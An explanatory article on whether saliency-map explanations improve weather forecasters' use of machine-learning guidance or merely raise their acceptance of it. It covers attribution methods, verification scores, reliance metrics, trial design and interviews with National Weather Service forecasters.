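# Do saliency explanations improve weather forecasters' decisions, or only their acceptance of AI guidance?

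## What is a saliency explanation, and how do forecasters use machine-learning guidance?

A saliency explanation shows which parts of a machine-learning model's input most influenced one of its outputs. In weather forecasting, it is usually a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the input radar image, satellite image or weather chart, with the strongest colours over the most influential areas. Researchers build these explanations because newer forecasting models learn their rules from past data and store them as numerical weights, sometimes many millions of them, which meteorologists can't read the way they would read an equation.

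In meteorology, guidance is any model output or tool that a forecaster consults before issuing a forecast. The forecaster may follow, adjust or ignore it. An explanation accompanies the guidance and describes how or why the model produced it. How useful the explanation can be depends a good deal on what the forecaster is doing at the time.

### From observations to a warning

Most forecasts still begin with physics-based models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of its motion and heat. The Met Office, the United Kingdom's weather service, says its forecasters compare several such models, including those of foreign centres, and check them against current observations. They also consult ensembles, in which a centre runs the same forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, and are more confident when the runs agree. If the day turns out cloudier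 than the model predicted, the forecaster changes the forecast, because the extra cloud can hold the temperature down and lead to fog overnight. Forecasters therefore routinely resolved disagreements between sources of guidance long before machine learning.

Forecasters have little time to do that job during severe thunderstorms. A University of Oklahoma lecture lists three American forecast products by lead time: outlooks (one to eight days), watches (one to four hours) and warnings (30 to 60 minutes). Outlooks and watches cover regions where severe storms may form, while a warning concerns a particular storm that threatens people now.

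The US National Weather Service's training guide *Warning Methodology* (2022) divides the work of issuing warnings into four steps. The forecaster first screens every storm in the area on a display that loops the past hour of radar data, with estimates of hail size and tracks of rotation. The forecaster then picks the storm that most needs attention, considering its surroundings, its recent growth, reports from the ground, the people in its path and any warning about to expire. Next, the forecaster analyzes that storm more closely, and finally decides whether to warn. An experienced forecaster should complete the cycle in about five minutes, then start again. If a storm without a warning already shows an unmistakable signature, such as debris lofted by a tornado, the forecaster skips the analysis and warns at once.

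A second training sheet, the National Weather Service's *The I-SPIDA Warning Workflow*, adds a step before these, in which the forecaster studies the air around the storms or gets a briefing on it from a colleague. The forecaster repeats this step every few cycles. Under this workflow, deciding not to warn is also a deliberate action.

No single product determines whether a forecaster issues a warning. *How are Severe Thunderstorm and Tornado Warnings Issued?*, from the National Weather Service office in Lincoln, Illinois, explains that forecasters form a conceptual model, a physical picture of how the situation is developing, and use it to choose which radar products to study. The office says speed is key because a faster decision gets the message out sooner. The forecaster then marks the storm on the screen, adjusts its projected track and selects the wording. According to National Weather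 Service training material, the default duration in most offices is 30 minutes for a tornado warning and 45 minutes for a severe thunderstorm warning.

These timings limit what an explanation can do. A heatmap that takes a minute to study uses a fifth of a warning cycle, but a forecaster drafting an outlook for the day after tomorrow can easily spare that minute.

### Machine-learning guidance in use

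Some machine-learning models forecast the whole global atmosphere. In December 2025, the National Weather Service's parent agency, NOAA, put three such systems into operation. The first, AIGFS, imitates the agency's physics-based Global Forecast System, and its developers fine-tuned a Google model to build it (Wang, Cui and colleagues, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025). The second, AIGEFS, is an ensemble version of AIGFS. The third, HGEFS, combines that ensemble with the older physics-based one. *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (insideHPC, 2025) reports that HGEFS consistently outperformed both ensembles in initial testing.

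The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves the national weather services of its member states, also runs a machine-learning system called AIFS. ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box* describes AIFS as fully operational. The Met Office runs a physics-based model operationally and is still developing a machine-learning model, FastNet, with the Alan Turing Institute. It expects future systems to blend the two approaches, partly because AI models may struggle with rare or extreme events, which are the events that warnings are meant for.

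For severe-weather warnings, machine learning turns the output of a physics-based model into the probability of a hazard. Storm-scale models simulate individual thunderstorms but do not predict the hazards directly, so forecasters apply rules of thumb to stand-ins such as updraft helicity, a measure of rotation in rising air. Flora, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Machine Learning-Based Watch-to-Warning Severe Weather Guidance*, trained two models to estimate these probabilities from Warn-on-Forecast System forecasts for 108 days between 2019 and 2023. The system is an ensemble that simulates storms up to six hours ahead over an area 900 km square. Each machine-learning model gives the probability of a tornado, large hail or damaging wind within 36 km of every point, two to six hours ahead.

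Both models outperformed a carefully calibrated probability based on updraft helicity alone, mainly where the forecast probabilities were high, but all three generally highlighted the same areas. The learned models inherit errors from the underlying storm simulation, and they mostly did not correct the positions of misplaced storms. A saliency map drawn over simulated fields can therefore correctly show that the model used a simulated storm, even when the real storm is two counties away.

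### How a saliency map is made

A trained network is a function $f$ that takes in many numbers and outputs, for example, the probability of hail at one place. An attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one particular output. A radar image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so it gets 10,000 scores. Colouring each pixel by its score produces the saliency map.

The simplest method computes the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ for each input $x_i$, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input alone changes slightly. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that the gradient is the machine-learning counterpart of adjoint sensitivity, which forecasting centres have long used to trace a forecast back to the starting conditions that mattered. They reproduce a case from Baño-Medina and colleagues,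 who computed both for the cyclone Xynthia. The gradients of an AI model and the adjoint of a physics-based model showed the same narrow filament of moisture to be the main driver of the storm's intensification.

However, a gradient measures sensitivity, which can be zero even when an input strongly influences the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only input. A hail model might behave similarly. Once a storm's rotation has pushed the probability close to 100%, a little more rotation barely changes it, so the gradient map would show almost nothing at the rotation, even though the rotation produced the forecast.

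Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of its input. In a linear model without a constant term, this product is exactly what the input adds to the output compared with an input of zero. The value used for comparison, here zero, is called the baseline.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, lets the user choose the baseline $x'$. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance each input has travelled:

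$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen to a few hundred steps. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the change in output from baseline to input. They call this property completeness.

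A toy example shows how much the methods can differ. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ might stand for the instability of the air and $x_2$ for wind shear, the change of wind with height. Today's values are (2, 3), so the output is 6. The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

The gradient is $x_2 = 3$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_1 = 2$ with respect to $x_2$. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. For integrated gradients, the inputs at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so the gradient there is $(3\alpha, 2\alpha)$. Its average over the path is $(1.5, 1)$, and multiplying by the distances 2 and 3 gives $(3, 3)$.

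| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Only the last row adds up to the output of 6. Gradient times input credits each variable with the whole product and so counts it twice. A forecaster shown the first row would conclude that instability mattered more today, while the other two rows show a tie. All three rows are arithmetically correct. The first shows that one more unit of instability would add 3 to the output and one more unit of shear would add 2, but it doesn't show how much each variable contributed to the 6.

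The baseline matters as much as the method. Moving it from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the integrated gradients result from (3, 3) to (2, 3), because the attributions now account for a rise in the output from 1 to 6. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) demonstrated the effect on a network that estimates the underlying global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. For 2022, the network estimated 15.4°C. With a baseline of zero everywhere, the attribution map highlighted broad areas of the tropics and middle latitudes, where the planet stores most of its heat. When the baseline was the average map for 1850–1880, the deep tropics became less prominent, and regions such as the Himalayas and the northern Pacific stood out.

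Some methods have a built-in baseline that isn't shown to the user. Gradient times input uses a baseline of zero, so an input of zero always gets a score of zero. On a radar image where zero means no echo, the map cannot highlight a gap in the rain, even if the gap changed the forecast. Developers often rescale each variable around its average first, in which case zero means "average" and the map describes departures from normal conditions.

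These differences also appear in a trained network. Higgs and colleagues trained one to imitate the Lorenz-63 equations, a three-variable chaotic system that meteorologists have long studied because small differences in its starting point can grow quickly. The results of seven attribution methods fell into three clusters: the plain gradient, methods with a built-in baseline, and methods with a chosen baseline. Near the centre of the system, where a small change can shift it into a different regime, the gradients for two of the variables peaked, but gradient times input gave both variables scores near zero because their values there were close to zero.

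Grad-CAM is a different method, suited to convolutional networks, which process images through successive layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last such layer produces a small map of where its pattern occurs in the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes how the method uses the gradient of the output with respect to these maps to work out how much each detector mattered, then combines the maps with those weights into one heatmap. The heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the standard image networks of the time. If it covered a domain 900 km across, each cell would be about 64 km wide, which is fine enough to locate a cluster of storms but not the part of a storm where a forecaster would search for rotation.

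### One forecast or the whole model, a map or a ranking

All these methods produce local explanations, meaning that each explains a single forecast. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a whole set of forecasts. Averaging local scores over many cases gives a global explanation but loses whatever was peculiar to each case. Global explanations are useful in training before the storm season, when they can show forecasters what a model usually responds to. A forecaster on shift who wants to know why the model gives 60% for this county this afternoon needs a local explanation.

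The type of explanation depends on the model's input. One of the models that Flora and colleagues trained, a set of decision trees, receives a table of 175 predictors for each grid point, such as the strongest simulated updraft nearby. The natural explanation for it is a ranked list of predictors. Their other model, a convolutional network with 32 million weights, receives 63 maps, and an attribution method can return a heatmap for each of them. They did not test either kind of explanation. A ranked list identifies which quantities influenced the prediction, but not where. A saliency map shows the locations, but if its designers merged the scores of several input maps into one picture, it may not show which quantities mattered. Merging often discards the sign as well, so forecasters can't tell whether a bright patch raised or lowered the probability.

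Like maps, rankings can be local or global. Higgs and colleagues describe a dew-point model for 35 weather stations in Bangladesh. Its developers ranked the inputs with SHAP, which averages each input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. The long-term trend ranked first, followed by indicators of day and night. A global ranking like this helps a developer choose inputs, but a forecaster can't use it to explain an odd value at one station tonight, and the developers used a separate method for individual forecasts.

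### What explanations are for, and how to score the forecasts

Saliency explanations are meant to help forecasters use machine-learning guidance better by showing what drove it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*, argue that meteorologists may be reluctant to rely on unexplained output when the stakes are high, and that developers cannot easily diagnose errors in a model they cannot inspect. Jesper Dramsch, a machine-learning specialist at ECMWF, expects explanations to "increase trust in the predictions that inform our decisions". The programme of a 2026 EGU conference session, *Building Trust in Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Science*, also lists diagnosing biases and failure modes, the situations in which a model tends to go wrong. But if a heatmap over a familiar storm structure makes forecasters more willing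 to follow the guidance whether it is right or wrong, they will accept more of it without necessarily making better decisions, and may make worse ones when the model fails. Higgs and colleagues also caution that an explanation can match what an expert already believes without reflecting what the model computed.

Which of the two happens is partly a question of verification, the comparison of forecasts with the weather that followed. For yes-or-no forecasts such as warnings, it begins with four counts. A hit is an event that the forecaster predicted and that occurred, a miss is an event without a forecast, a false alarm is a forecast without an event, and a correct negative is a quiet case rightly left alone. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group on the subject, defines the usual scores from these counts:

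- Probability of detection is hits divided by hits plus misses, the share of events that had a forecast.
- Success ratio is hits divided by hits plus false alarms, the share of forecasts that came true.
- Critical success index is hits divided by hits, misses and false alarms together.

Suppose a forecaster has 30 hits, 10 misses and 30 false alarms. The probability of detection is 30/40, or 0.75; the success ratio is 30/60, or 0.50; and the critical success index is 30/70, or 0.43. Raising the probability of detection tends to lower the success ratio, because a forecaster who issues more warnings will catch more events but also raise more false alarms.

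None of the three measures uses correct negatives, which is an advantage for rare events. If the example also included 930 correct negatives, the forecaster would have been right 960 times in 1,000, the same as someone who never warned.

Probability forecasts need other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The Brier skill score compares it with the score of a simple reference forecast, usually the event's long-term frequency:

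$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{reference}}}$$

A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means no improvement on the reference forecast. Over ten days with one storm, a reference forecast of 10% every day has a Brier score of 0.09. A forecaster who gives 70% on the stormy day and 10% on the rest has a Brier score of 0.018, for a skill score of 0.8. Real severe-weather forecasts score much lower. The updraft-helicity baseline of Flora and colleagues reached 0.19 at its best setting during development.

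The remaining two measures cover every threshold for converting a probability into a yes-or-no forecast. The ROC (relative operating characteristic) curve plots the probability of detection against the false alarm rate, the share of quiet cases for which an event was wrongly forecast. The area under it is 1 for perfect discrimination between events and quiet cases and 0.5 for none. This area does not measure whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall. The performance diagram plots the probability of detection against the success ratio. The area under its curve is the average success ratio, weighted by how much each step down in threshold increases the probability of detection. A forecast without skill gets an area equal to the event's frequency in the data, so Flora and colleagues rescale the measure to make that level zero.

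For rare events, the two areas can give very different impressions. In the example with 930 correct negatives, the false alarm rate is 30 out of 960, or about 3%, which looks excellent on a ROC curve. On the performance diagram, the same forecaster has a success ratio of 0.50, meaning half of the warnings are false alarms.

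## How can a study tell better decisions from greater acceptance?

When the guidance is more accurate than the forecaster, even a meaningless heatmap will raise the verification score if it makes the forecaster follow the guidance more often. A higher score therefore does not prove that an explanation has improved the forecaster's judgement. A study has to record when forecasters follow the guidance, as well as how often they are right.

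### How accuracy can rise through acceptance alone

Suppose a forecaster makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts. The guidance is right in 80 of them, the forecaster working alone is right in 70, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 56 cases (0.8 × 0.7 × 100) and both are wrong in 6. They disagree in the other 38, where the guidance is right 24 times and the forecaster 14 times.

If the forecaster keeps every forecast that the guidance agrees with, only those 38 cases can change the result. A forecaster who switches to the guidance in half of them, regardless of which side is right, gains 12 of the 24 cases where the guidance is right and keeps 7 of the 14 where the forecaster is right, which makes 56 + 12 + 7 = 75 correct forecasts. If an explanation raises switching to three quarters, again regardless of which side is right, the total becomes 56 + 18 + 3.5 = 77.5. Accuracy improves,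 but the forecaster is no better at recognising wrong guidance and abandons 10.5 correct forecasts instead of 7.

A more useful explanation might lead the forecaster to switch in three quarters of the disagreements where the guidance is right, but in only one quarter of those where it is wrong. That gives 56 + 18 + 10.5 = 84.5, the only one of the three results that beats the guidance alone.

The same habits have different effects in weather that the guidance handles badly. Suppose the guidance is right in only 40 cases out of 100, while the forecaster is still right in 70. They now disagree in 54 cases, and the forecaster is right in 42 of those.

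| Forecaster's behaviour in disagreements | Right, when guidance scores 80 | Right, when guidance scores 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 70 | 70 |
| Switches in half | 75 | 55 |
| Switches in three quarters | 77.5 | 47.5 |
| Switches in three quarters if guidance is right, one quarter if wrong | 84.5 | 68.5 |
| Always switches | 80 | 40 |

The extra acceptance that gained 2.5 correct forecasts in ordinary weather loses 7.5 here. Even the discriminating forecaster does slightly worse than with no guidance, because wrong guidance is now so common that accepting a quarter of it loses 10.5 correct forecasts, while accepting correct guidance gains only 9.

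Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the general formula. Let $p_F$ be the forecaster's accuracy and $p_G$ the guidance's, and let $h$ and $w$ be the rates at which the forecaster switches when the guidance is right and when it is wrong:

$$\text{accuracy} = p_F\,p_G + p_F(1-p_G)(1-w) + (1-p_F)\,p_G\,h$$

When $h$ and $w$ both equal the same rate $s$, this simplifies to $p_F + s(p_G - p_F)$, a straight line from the forecaster's own accuracy to the guidance's. Indiscriminate switching therefore cannot make a forecaster more accurate than the better of the two. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, proved a similar result for people who see the advice from the start and cannot tell when it is wrong. The expected accuracy of such people rises steadily as they follow more of the advice, but never exceeds the accuracy of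 the advice itself.

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, since forecasters and models draw on much of the same data and may miss the same storms. If the forecaster and the guidance were both wrong in 15 cases instead of 6, indiscriminate switching would still give 75 and 77.5 correct forecasts, but the discriminating forecaster would get 80, no better than the guidance. Choosing correctly in all 20 disagreements would give only 85, compared with 94 when errors are independent. Forecasters could exceed 85 only if an explanation made them doubt guidance they already agreed with.

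Two explanations can also produce the same accuracy even if one makes people follow advice less often and the other makes them follow it more often. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine advice that is right 70% of the time and people who follow half of it at random, so that half of their decisions are right. With one explanation, people follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. With another, they follow 90%, and all the advice they reject is correct. Both groups now make the right decision 60% of the time.

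Accuracy can rise even when people become less likely to reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time, so someone who always agreed with it would have scored 75%. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the advice alone to 66.9% with a more detailed breakdown and explanations, while the share of wrong advice that participants rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

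All these totals give equal weight to a miss and a false alarm. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases are severe storms and a miss does as much harm as ten false alarms. A forecaster with 10 misses and 5 false alarms is right 85 times, while one with 4 misses and 16 false alarms is right only 80 times. But the first forecaster's errors do as much harm as 105 false alarms, and the second's as much as 56. Wrongly accepting guidance not to warn is then far more harmful than wrongly accepting guidance to warn, so a study should count the two separately.

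### Counting reliance

Researchers often summarise behaviour in disagreements with two ratios, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calculates from four outcomes. Relative AI reliance is the share of the time that people switch to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of the time that they keep their own answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. Both would ideally equal 1. In the example, both are 0.5 before the explanation. The explanation that merely persuades raises relative AI reliance to 0.75 but lowers relative self-reliance to 0.25, while the one that helps the forecaster tell right advice from wrong raises both to 0.75.

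A study that reports only relative AI reliance or only relative self-reliance can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on input features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

Berger and colleagues instead use two measures from signal detection theory. Let $h$ and $w$ be the rates at which people accept guidance when it is right and when it is wrong, and let $z$ convert a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Discrimination is then $d' = z(h) - z(w)$, and bias is $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(h) + z(w)]$. A negative $c$ indicates a general readiness to accept. Raising both rates from one half to three quarters leaves $d'$ at 0 and shifts $c$ from 0 to −0.67, whereas the helpful explanation leaves $c$ at 0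 and raises $d'$ to 1.35. Across ten datasets from other fields, people who disagreed with AI advice adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.4. At those rates, the forecaster in the example would get 75.4 right, barely more than by tossing a coin in each disagreement.

Studies also define overreliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that about half counted every final answer that matched wrong advice, even if the person had already made the same mistake alone. By that count, the forecaster who switches in half the disagreements follows wrong guidance in 13 of 20 cases (65%), including six in which the forecaster had made the same mistake before seeing the guidance.

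### Why trust and usefulness ratings are not enough

Stated trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole. Perceived usefulness is an opinion about how much it helps, and reliance is what the forecaster does with it in a particular case. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect decisions. A forecaster with five minutes for each round of storms may follow guidance they distrust because they have no time to check it. Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, and such trust is a poor guide to what they will do when it disagrees.

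People's ratings give some information about how they use AI advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in following. Ratings can also rise with both accuracy and overreliance. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) measured how closely people felt related to the AI, partly through questions about trust, and found that this score correlated with accuracy (0.26) and almost as strongly with overreliance (0.22).

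Forecasters' feeling that they understand a model is also an unreliable measure of whether they do. In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 people used a system that classified the sentiment of text. Explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how well people predicted its answers, and those who trusted it more tended to predict it less well. To test whether forecasters understand a hail model, a researcher should therefore ask them to predict its output for storms they haven't seen, then compare their predictions with the actual output.

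### Comparing forecasters with an ideal user

Counting right and wrong outcomes can also mislead, because following the guidance can be the best choice even when the guidance turns out to be wrong. A forecaster who knows only that the guidance is right 80% of the time, and that their own forecasts are right 70% of the time, should follow the guidance whenever the two disagree. An outcome count would still classify this as overreliance each time the guidance was wrong.

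*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with a hypothetical ideal user. This user sees the same case, the same advice and the person's own first answer, and knows how often the advice and the first answer are each right in such circumstances. The ideal user chooses whichever answer has the better expected score. The scoring rule can penalize misses and false alarms differently.

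Suppose there are 100 forecasts for each of the two kinds of weather in the table, and that anyone can in principle tell which kind they are facing. Always following the guidance gives 120 correct forecasts out of 200, and never following it gives 140. The better of these, 140, is the baseline, which requires no judgement about individual cases. The ideal user follows the guidance in ordinary weather and ignores it in difficult weather, which gives 80 + 70 = 150. Better use of the kind of weather to decide when to follow the guidance could therefore add at most 10 correct forecasts to the baseline.

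A forecaster who switches to the guidance in half of all disagreements gets 75 + 55 = 130 forecasts right, 20 fewer than the ideal user. Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall by calculating how many forecasts the ideal user would get right if required to follow the guidance equally often, which here means in 46 of the 92 disagreements. The ideal user would follow it in all 38 disagreements in ordinary weather and 8 in difficult weather, and get about 145.6 forecasts right. So 4.4 of the 20 lost forecasts come from following the guidance too often (reliance loss), and the other 15.6 from following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

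For a forecaster who switches in three quarters of disagreements, the shortfall is 25, of which 17.2 is reliance loss and 7.8 is discrimination loss. That forecaster would gain most from learning that the guidance is less accurate overall than they assume. The more sceptical forecaster mainly needs help recognising the weather in which the guidance fails. A saliency map might conceivably help with that, but simple accuracy figures would more directly correct the first forecaster's overestimate of the guidance.

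The discriminating forecaster in the table would get 153 right, more than the ideal user. This is possible only if the forecaster knows something besides the kind of weather, such as a report from a storm spotter. A fair comparison must give the ideal user that information too. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) suggests using people's unaided decisions as a stand-in for what they privately know.

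The same paper proves that an ideal user who already has a model's input and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. A saliency map contains no further evidence about the storm, so it can help a forecaster only by drawing attention to something in the radar data or the guidance that they would otherwise overlook or misread.

The paper separates three quantities. The theoretic value is how much an ideal user gains from knowing the details of each case rather than only the overall odds. The human-complementary value is how much of the available information people leave unused when they decide unaided. The behavioural value is how much people's scores change when they receive the explanation. Researchers can estimate the first two before showing anyone a heatmap, using archived weather data and a pilot in which forecasters work without explanations. If forecasters already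 use nearly all the useful information in the data, even an excellent explanation can add little.

### A trial that could separate the two

In a suitable trial, forecasters would first study the observations and record their own forecast. They would then be randomly assigned to see the guidance alone, with an explanation, or with an uninformative explanation, and issue a final forecast. The main trial with forecasters, which used guidance from the Warn-on-Forecast System, introduced guidance and explanations together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the explanations.

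Recording each forecaster's own forecast before they see the guidance shows where the two disagree, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included such a step. However, Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, and many workplaces present the advice from the start. When Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrests, they found that deciding first reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. Every group in the proposed trial would forecast first, so comparisons between groups would remain fair, but forecasters might follow the guidance more or less often than they would in a forecast office. Adding a group that sees the guidance immediately would show how large any difference is.

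The study includes an uninformative explanation because the mere presence of an explanation can change behaviour. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes several studies in which uninformative explanations raised trust or agreement. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed, heatmaps of influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heatmaps of randomly chosen words raised it by 7. Without the random heatmaps, readers would have credited the whole 10-point gain to the content of the real ones.

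Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used a placebo to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of simply having text there. The presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence, and explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, although the judges were language models standing in for people. In a study of forecasters, a placebo saliency map taken from another afternoon might highlight clear air, and forecasters could then tell it was fake. Researchers could instead move the bright patch on the real map onto a storm that had little influence on the model, keeping the patch's size and smoothness the same.

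The trial also needs enough cases of wrong guidance. A few weeks of live weather may not supply them, but with archived cases the designers can choose how many to include. Mishra and colleagues, for instance, fixed their AI's accuracy at 75% whether its assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed or conflicted, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Too many failures would make forecasters warier than they would be at work. Researchers should therefore report behaviour separately for right and wrong guidance, then weight the results by how often each occurs in practice.

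The required number of cases is larger than it may seem. Suppose forecasters follow wrong guidance 60% of the time, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 45%. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it is real (80% power), using a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The usual approximation for each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.45 \times 0.55]}{(0.60 - 0.45)^2} \approx 170$$

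Each of the three groups would need to make 170 independent decisions on wrong guidance. If the guidance errs one time in ten, that takes 1,700 forecasts per group, or 5,100 in total. Selecting cases so that it errs one time in four would reduce the total to 2,040. Comparing real maps with the placebo, an uninformative map, could require far more. If the placebo lowered overreliance to 50% and a real map lowered it to 45%, confirming the difference would take about 1,560 wrong-guidance decisions per group. The researchers would also have to check that forecasters had not started to reject correct guidance, since general scepticism lowers overreliance too.

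The experiment on car prices collected 3,840 decisions, but each of its four versions produced only about 240 decisions about wrong advice, too few for an overall test to confirm that rejection rates differed. The decisions must also be independent. In the experiment, accuracy varied considerably between car listings, but hardly at all between participants once the analysis allowed for the listings. If the same is true of storms, recruiting more forecasters cannot make up for a shortage of cases. Thirty forecasters who each see the same six badly forecast storms make 180 decisions, but a saliency map that happened to suit two of those storms could determine the result.

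## What do forecasters want an explanation to tell them?

US forecasters tell researchers that they mostly want to know when machine-learning guidance fails, how well it has performed and what went into it. They show less interest in which inputs most influenced the model's output, which is what a saliency map shows.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with 16 National Weather Service forecasters, each from a different local office. The interviews took place between October 2021 and May 2022. The forecasters had one to 29 years of experience, with a median of 16. Before the interview, each forecaster recalled a recent severe-weather event that had been hard to forecast. With that event in mind, they rated 20 attributes of guidance as essential, useful but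 not essential, or not necessary. They rated each attribute twice, once for learning to use new guidance and once for using it on shift.

### What forecasters called essential

At least half of the forecasters called 13 of the 20 attributes essential in one setting or both.

| Setting in which at least half called it essential | Attribute |
|---|---|
| Training and operations | Comparing the guidance with observations |
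| | Knowing its failure modes |
| | Knowing how it verifies |
| | Knowing how it verifies compared with other guidance |
| | Being able to interact with it |
| | Sampling the product to see the inputs behind an output |
| | Knowing what the input variables are |
| Training only | Knowing why it works or fails |
| | Knowing how it derives its output |
| | Knowing what data its developers trained it on |
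| | Examining its predictions for past cases |
| Operations only | Comparing it with similar guidance for the same time |
| | Seeing how it changes over time |

One of the 20 items came close to describing a saliency map: knowing what information the guidance treated as most important, with rankings of input variables and attribution heatmaps as examples. This item is not among the 13, so apparently fewer than eight forecasters called it essential in either setting. Knowing how each input is weighted, or how it affects the outcome, is also missing from the 13. Forecasters may still have considered both kinds of information useful. Because the first item combined rankings with heatmaps, forecasters could not say they wanted only one of them.

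With only 16 respondents, the 50% cutoff is imprecise. If eight of 16 randomly chosen forecasters call something essential, the true share among all forecasters could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. An attribute with seven votes is therefore hardly different from one with eight. The survey shows that this group had no strong demand for heatmaps, but it can't establish that forecasters in general consider them inessential.

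To see the inputs behind an output, a forecaster can sample the product by picking a point on the map and reading the values there, such as the simulated wind shear. An attribution would also give a score for how much the shear contributed to the probability of hail. At least half of the forecasters considered the values essential, but not the scores.

At least half of forecasters wanted to know the failure modes both in training and on shift, but interest in the reasons for success or failure reached 50% only in training. A forecaster on shift who knows that a hail model regularly overpredicts in a certain kind of weather can correct for it without remembering why it does so.

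### How forecasters test new guidance

In the interviews, forecasters thought aloud while reviewing one of two experimental products. Nine reviewed a neural network that estimates whether a simulated storm is a supercell (a long-lived rotating storm), part of a line of storms, or disorganized. The other seven reviewed a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that gives the probability of hail at least 2.54 cm across. Both products forecast up to 36 hours ahead and were new to the forecasters.

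Many forecasters began by comparing the output with their conceptual model. Forecaster 10 rated the storm-type guidance 8 out of 10 for trustworthiness because the storms developed as expected, but added that a mismatch wouldn't necessarily have meant the guidance was wrong. Forecaster 1 read the probabilities of different storm types together as a realistic situation, a line of storms with perhaps an embedded supercell. Simulated radar images beneath the probabilities helped with these comparisons.

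Forecaster 5 asked what the inputs were because a supercell was predicted behind the leading line of storms, where the forecaster would not normally expect one. They wanted to look at each input, perhaps starting with the updraft helicity tracks. Cains and colleagues see an opportunity for explanations here, since an attribution could show which variables raised the supercell probability.

Of the examples in the interviews, this one best supports using a saliency map, because the forecaster disagrees with the guidance. If the map highlighted a patch of simulated rotation, the forecaster could check whether other models produced the same rotation, and doubt the supercell if they did not. The map would save time by showing the forecaster what to check, but the evidence would come from the other models.

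Forecaster 9 could also work more efficiently if they knew that the guidance already took wind shear and instability into account, because they would not need to check all the other parameters themselves. But a forecaster who stopped checking shear separately would not notice an error in the simulated shear, and the error would pass into the forecast.

Most of this learning has to happen before the storm season, because forecasters have only about five minutes for a warning cycle. Forecaster 1 wanted to know how the guidance derived its probabilities, but in preseason training rather than on the day of a severe event. Forecaster 9 was happy to learn as much as possible, though "obviously not in a warning scenario". Others said they had more products than they could look at and too little time to study how each one worked. Saliency maps might therefore fit better into training, where forecasters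 could study them alongside archived cases, including some that the model got wrong.

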